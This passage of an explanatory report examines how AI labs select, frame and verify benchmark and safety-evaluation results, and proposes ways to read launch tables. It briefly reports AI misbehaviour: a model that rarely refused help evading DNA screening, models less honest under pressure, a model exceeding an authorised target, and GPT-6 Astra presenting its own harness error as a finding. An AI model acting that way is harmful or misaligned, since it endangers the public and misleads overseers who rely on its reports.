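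The AI research threshold is also open to dispute. Anthropic decided that its models are below the threshold partly because it has not seen AI double the pace of its progress for a sustained period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagrees with that decision for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is below 2, but too close to it for anyone to be confident about whether the pace has doubled.

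METR's testing before a release doesn't settle the matter either. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks for its capability testing. It says the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to those for AI research and for novel weapons. Such updates may well be improvements, but the same company writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and judges the results.

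On biology, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a rule for combining these results, readers could disagree about whether they show a worrying jump or a model that is still far from dangerous.

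The rule for combining test results can matter more than the choice of tests. Suppose a lab runs five independent tests and the model has a 30% chance of exceeding the limit on each. If one high result is enough to trigger new safeguards, the chance of triggering them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five must be high, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Real results tend to rise together, which narrows this range, but a lab that chooses the rule after seeing the scores still has a lot of control over whether the safeguards are triggered.

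Some new tests have no threshold for concerning results. One outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, and Turner quotes OpenAI's statement that it does not yet have a threshold for this test. This is normal, since a lab needs some results before it can set a sensible threshold. It would be more suspicious if OpenAI still had none after several models, or set one only after seeing the next model's score.

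Outside testers can prompt changes to a model even without a threshold. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its external filters turned off, that rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw affected a second line of defence.

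### What the STREAM comparison found

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) checked three system cards against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The cards, published between April and June 2025, were for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements, and invited the companies to object before finalising the results. The researchers had helped to write STREAM. It came out after the cards, so the labs were not ignoring an existing standard. The researchers also chose cards that were unusually detailed for the time, so a typical card would probably have done worse.

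Between them, the three cards at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. But no single test came close to that total. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

No card met the other seven criteria. None included an example question or a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. None stated concretely what results would have changed the conclusion about the risk, and Mowshowitz was still asking for this a year later.

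Three examples show how much such details matter:

- **Missing human scores.** Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the virology test.
- **An easier version.** On the multiple-choice version of that virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On a harder version that requires every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.
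- **A private test.** Anthropic reported results on 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether these required planning or only the recall of facts. With so few questions, each one also changes the score by 3 points.

OpenAI's choice of test for o3 seems to have hidden a dangerous improvement, but the evidence that this was deliberate is weak because SecureBio didn't publish its recommendation to use the harder version until after o3's card came out. OpenAI has since adopted a version with several correct options and lists it in its October 2026 biology card.

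### Bias and other social effects

Safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes and set no thresholds that would require tests for bias, privacy or environmental impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly, but they can't measure the energy a lab used in training or find out how it paid its data workers.

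The researchers also interviewed developers, who said that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. The interviews are more direct evidence of a commercial motive than a table of scores.

Open-weight models show a similar imbalance. Chae and colleagues found terms related to bias in the documentation of 183 of the 500 most-downloaded models, compared with 288 for information security and 256 for weapons and other hazardous materials. These figures overstate how much testing developers do, because many include only a general warning and don't describe how they tested the model.

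Anthropic's system cards cover bias, but no heading in the first nine chapters of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mentions it. OpenAI may cover bias under another heading or in a separate publication.

### Capability presented as safety

A lab can also report a safety test on which any more capable model would do better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of models' scores on capability benchmarks and used the first principal component as a measure of general capability, as Burnham later did in the "Claudiness" analysis. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability.

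Their measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A lab could expect to climb that safety ranking just by training a more capable model. If the safety ranks were 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 instead, the squared differences would add up to 14 and ρ would be only 0.3.

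Models' scores on many safety benchmarks, though not on some tests of bias, improved closely in line with their general capability. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. A lab that wants to appear safe therefore has a reason to prefer tests like TruthfulQA, though the correlations can't show that any lab chose its tests for that reason.

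A high correlation undermines a lab's claim that a better score shows progress on safety in particular. The test can still be useful, since users benefit from more truthful answers whether or not the lab did any special safety work. The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample, and it can fall once some labs start training for the safety property directly.

Later tests try to separate safety from capability. MASK, which Ren and other researchers introduced in 2025, first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The researchers found that larger models knew more but were not more honest. Anthropic now includes MASK in its system cards and reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, despite being more capable than most of them. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish that result if it only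 wanted to present capability as safety.

Behaviour tests that a lab makes itself bring a different problem, because the lab can choose which aspect of behaviour to advertise. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic announces the best result so far on its own automated behaviour audit. In the system card, it reports that the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests than any other model it evaluated. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, so the two results don't conflict, but it put only the first near the top of the announcement.

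### When a lower score is a selling point

On some behaviour tests, a lower number is better. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which its model went beyond an authorised target had fallen from 48% to 0% on a new test that OpenAI had built itself. A result of zero is hard to interpret without the number of trials. After 100 trials with no failures, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

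Moonshot advertised a loss of ability, which is less common. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. TNW reported in October 2026 that this had reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

How large the sacrifice looks depends on the comparison. The model failed twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%, but it kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, or about 83%. For someone worried about attacks, the rise from 33% to 81% matters more than the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up.

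Moonshot still had a good reason to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so this is one of the few protections that stay with the model. A skilled user could undo it, though, by training the model on that material. The commercial cost was probably small, since most customers don't need a model that can attack computers, and some may prefer one that is worse at it.

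A low score works as advertising only if readers can see that the lab chose it. Moonshot needed the 90.5% to make the 81% look like restraint. Anthropic's table similarly shows Mythos beside Fable, which also lets vetted customers see what they would gain by applying for Mythos. Outsiders can check Moonshot's 81% because the weights are public, but they can't check the size of the reduction without a copy of the model trained on the removed material.

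## Limiting the room for selective reporting

Labs have so much freedom over their launch tables mainly because nobody requires them to report particular results. Researchers, evaluators and lawmakers have begun to narrow that freedom. Most of their remedies make published scores easier to check, but only a few address results that labs withhold.

### Common formats and shared databases

Two related projects from June 2026 collect published scores in a standard form. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a file format and a public database. Each record includes who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and whether higher scores are better or worse. Once the maintainers accept a record, contributors can change it only by filing a visible correction, which would make unannounced edits like those to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post easier to spot.

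The database also keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, it lists scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the MMLU exam, a difference due entirely to the evaluation harness. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results, converted from 31 formats, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

*Evaluation Cards* uses these records, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and merges the different names that people give to one model. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Each score gets a full path, so a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" turns out to refer to the subset MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. The project found large gaps in what people report:

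| What the project measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat them | 96.5% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party has reported | 98.2% |
| Cases with several reporting organisations in which scores differ by more than the project's 5% threshold | 51.9% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |

For results that both a developer and an outsider reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and developers none. This probably exaggerates labs' secrecy, because a lab may have described its settings in a system card without anyone entering them in the database. Many of the models are also too obscure for a second party to bother testing. The disagreement figure is harder to discount, although people may be more likely to retest a model when they already doubt its score.

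A shared format helps readers catch mismatched versions and undisclosed harnesses, but a lab can still keep a bad result out of every database by not publishing it. *Evaluation Cards* and *Every Eval Ever* also accept incomplete records, because evaluators have mostly ignored earlier reporting forms that demanded more work. Thirty organisations contributed results to *Evaluation Cards*. *Every Eval Ever* involved researchers at Meta, IBM and Cisco, but none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so volunteers may have to copy in those three labs' scores.

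### Rules for retiring a benchmark

A lab that decides for itself when a test has become useless can drop it at a convenient moment. Retirement rules would give that decision to the benchmark's maintainers and set the grounds for it in advance. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (Joaquin et al., 2025) proposes criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or in part.

Suppose SWE-bench Verified's maintainers had promised in 2024 to retire it if an audit found more than 10% of its tasks faulty. OpenAI's audit put the share at 16% or more, so the rule would have retired the benchmark for every lab at once, including Anthropic, which was ahead. OpenAI's motives would have mattered less. But a lab that was behind could still have chosen which benchmark to audit, and a rule like this can't make a lab report its score on a benchmark that is still sound.

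Outside evaluators have adopted parts of the idea. Artificial Analysis gives the status of each test and sometimes keeps only the useful part of one, such as 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2. Epoch AI announced a programme of benchmark audits in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported four new verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Too little information had been published about four other benchmarks to reach a verdict, which suggests that maintainers need to document their tests better before any retirement rule can work. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for marking a benchmark as deprecated, but the field is optional.

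### Naming the tests in advance

Medicine had a similar problem, with researchers measuring many outcomes in a trial and publishing the best. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before it enrols patients. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began registering these trials, showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

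An AI lab could likewise publish a list of benchmarks, with versions and harnesses, and promise to report every score. A missing score would then be much stronger evidence of a weak result, because readers could assume the lab had run the test.

A list of benchmarks published a week before launch could already reflect the results, because labs run benchmarks throughout training. A list that covers every flagship release in the coming year would be safer. Since tests can saturate within months, the lab should be free to add benchmarks but should remove one only under a published retirement rule. Even then, it could choose mostly benchmarks in subjects where it expects to lead.

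Frontier labs don't generally register in advance which benchmarks they will report in launch tables. Their safety frameworks come closest, because they are written before a model exists and list the dangers to assess, but they leave the lab considerable freedom over the exact tests. *Evaluation Cards* includes advance registration in its reporting framework but not in its database, which records only what appears in published documents.

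### Fixed sets run by outsiders

An outside evaluator can also limit selective reporting by running the same tests on every model, because the lab then can't choose which results appear. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2* ranks the model first of 74 for its score of 65, but last of 73 for cost per task, a figure missing from Anthropic's launch table.

#### The Artificial Analysis index

The current index, version 5.0.1, combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25% of the score. The company's own tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, make up 30%. Another 25% comes from tests by businesses with products to sell: FrontierCode by Cognition, AutomationBench by the software company Zapier, and GDP.pdf by Surge AI, which supplies training data.

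These weights can decide which model leads when scores are close. The company converts a model's chess-style rating on AA-Briefcase to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 400-point lead wins about ten of every eleven comparisons. That lead adds 20 points to the AA-Briefcase component and 3 to the whole index. The 3 points equal Fable 5.2's lead over the next models.

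AA-Briefcase uses AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as graders to limit favouritism towards any one family. This is sensible, but Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot have no model among the graders, so they would not benefit if graders do favour models from their own family.

The evaluator also changes what its index contains. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how version 4.0 moved from saturated knowledge tests towards business tasks. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models and one banking test, which left the rankings mostly unchanged. After a larger revision, Fable 5.1's 66 to 61 lead over GPT-6 Astra became a tie at 53, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026). Anyone who quotes the index without naming the version can pick whichever result they prefer.

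Artificial Analysis earns money from business subscriptions and from private testing for AI companies. Audible's *Artificial Analysis*, a description of an interview with the founders, adds that nobody can pay for a place on the public leaderboard and that the company tests models through anonymous accounts so labs can't give it special treatment. Its private clients still include the kind of companies it ranks.

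Its backers include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Adam D'Angelo. Standout's *artificial analysis*, a job listing, links them respectively to Meta, the AI lab SSI and OpenAI, and puts the total raised at $3.5 million. Another backer, Shawn Wang (swyx), hosted the founders on Latent Space, the podcast that published that interview. Readers should know about these connections, although they are not evidence of bias and the backers' ties are to competing labs.

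#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that has relied mostly on philanthropic grants, although OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath problems. Its index combined 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to the personal site *llm benchmarks*. Few models have taken all of them. Those on the site had scores on between 4 and 21, with a median of 8, so Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to compare models that took different tests. In its usual form,

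expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply scores rise with capability. Take a model with a C of 166 and two benchmarks with an a of 0.1. It should score 83% if D is 150 and 40% if D is 170. Both scores are consistent with the same capability, so a lab gains nothing if its model happens to have taken only easy tests.

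The formula adjusts for the difficulty of the tests but not for their subject. Lee found GPT-6 Astra stronger in mathematics than in software engineering, so its overall score depends partly on how many tests of each kind it took. Scores also change as Epoch AI re-estimates them. Lee reported a score of 164 for Fable 5.1, but by 23 October the score was 166.

#### A tie on the index, 17 points apart at work

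*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) shows how much a single index can hide. In the first round, in October, six models did tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, such as planning research and designing graphics. The score is the share of Epoch AI's criteria for human employees that the work meets, and only 100% would justify handing over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. Astra presented this as a finding about the models' abilities.

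Hong reported in November that, among newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This mismatch may be partly because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, while much of this work calls for judgement. Labs also sometimes train for the benchmarks.

The gap is large, but the October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 25/√11, or 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger on a different set of tasks. The round also measures the work of only one research organisation.

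Other outside comparisons of the same two models disagree:

| Set of tests | Who chose the contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Artificial Analysis | Fable 5.2 ahead |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Roughly level |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch AI | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| GDPx | A research firm with 14 data suppliers | GPT-6.2 Astra ahead |

Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of GDPx because they wanted to cover the fields where expensive models matter most. That is reasonable, but other evaluators have chosen differently. Fixed sets of tests stop a lab from choosing its own for each launch, but the lab can still choose which outside evaluator's results to quote.

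### Whether rankings are more reliable than scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed about a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that flawed tests have still driven progress partly because the ranking of models can be right even when the scores are wrong. The standard example comes from Recht and colleagues (2019), who built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed because every model lost about the same amount.

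Repairing SWE-bench Pro shrank Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol but left Opus 5 ahead, which gives the argument some support. On ARC-AGI-3, however, changing the harness reversed the ranking of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Differences in how much models have been prepared for a benchmark can also distort a ranking. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing, and found that rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models but usually not with closed ones.

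Hardt's argument helps much less when a lab picks the tests. Suppose model B beats model A on 60% of all benchmarks. If the lab that made A can choose among ten independent benchmarks, the chance that A wins at least one is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. The lab can then truthfully advertise a first place, but readers learn almost nothing from it about which model is better. If an outsider fixes the same ten tests in advance and counts the wins, A comes out ahead only 17% of the time and draws 20% of the time. Real benchmarks overlap, so the 99.4% would be lower and the 17% higher, but the fixed set would still be far more informative. Readers can therefore put some trust in the order of models within a row if one tester ran them all under the same conditions, but not in the number of rows a lab wins in its own table.

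### Evaluators inside the labs

Only someone with inside access can compare what a lab measured with what it published. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

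OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could expose a lab that hides a worrying safety result. They are less likely to affect launch tables, since the evaluators mainly study risk and may have no reason to ask why a coding score is missing. Unpublished benchmark results could also count as confidential, and a report that arrives a month after launch comes too late for most news coverage. The labs could address much of this, without revealing trade secrets, by letting an evaluator publish at launch how many capability benchmarks the lab ran on the final model and how many it reported.

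### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report with each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

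The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under that chapter, a lab sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its riskier models. The report includes the results of the lab's own risk evaluations and, in most cases, of independent ones. The lab publishes at most a summary, only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

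Both sets of rules make it harder for labs to hide the results of risk tests, though labs keep much of the choice over which tests to run. Neither requires labs to publish a coding or mathematics score, or to explain why they stopped reporting one. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a sentence in a release announcement. The prohibition does not cover a selective table of office-work benchmarks.

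General advertising law applies more broadly. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when testing had found 53% accuracy on general content. That case concerned a claim without adequate evidence, while most launch tables contain accurate scores. The EU's directive on comparative advertising may be more relevant to launch tables, because it requires comparisons with a competitor to use features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". A rival could argue that a row based on a private test is not verifiable, or that a handful of favourable tests is not representative. It is uncertain how a court would apply those words to a benchmark table.

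### A procedure for reading a launch table

A journalist can do the first seven steps in about an hour. A buyer should do all nine.

1. Save a dated copy of the announcement. Check that every row names the same model, and that customers can buy that version at that effort setting.
2. Compare the table with the one for the lab's previous model. List the benchmarks that have gone, then look for them in the system card.
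3. For each one still missing, check whether rivals report it and whether an outsider has tested the new model on it. Take the omission seriously if the test is cheap, still useful and in the lab's last table.
4. Read the notes to find out who produced the rivals' scores, and check one rival's scores against another lab's table.
5. Cross out the benchmarks that the lab made or paid for. See whether the model still leads on the rest.
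6. Find the number of tasks, n, behind each important lead. Treat a lead of less than about 100/√n percentage points as a tie, which means 7 points for 200 tasks. Smaller leads can be real when scores are close to 0% or 100%.
7. Look up two independent indices and record their versions, the effort setting and the cost per task. If they disagree, report both. Ask the lab which other benchmarks it ran on the released model and when it chose the ones in the table.
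8. Pick 30 or more tasks from your own work, and write down what would count as a pass before any model attempts them. Run the leading candidates at the settings you would pay for, and have someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
9. Work out the cost of each acceptable result, including the time people spend checking and correcting it. With 30 tasks, only a gap of about 18 points or more clearly separates two models, so if the gap is smaller, choose the cheaper one.
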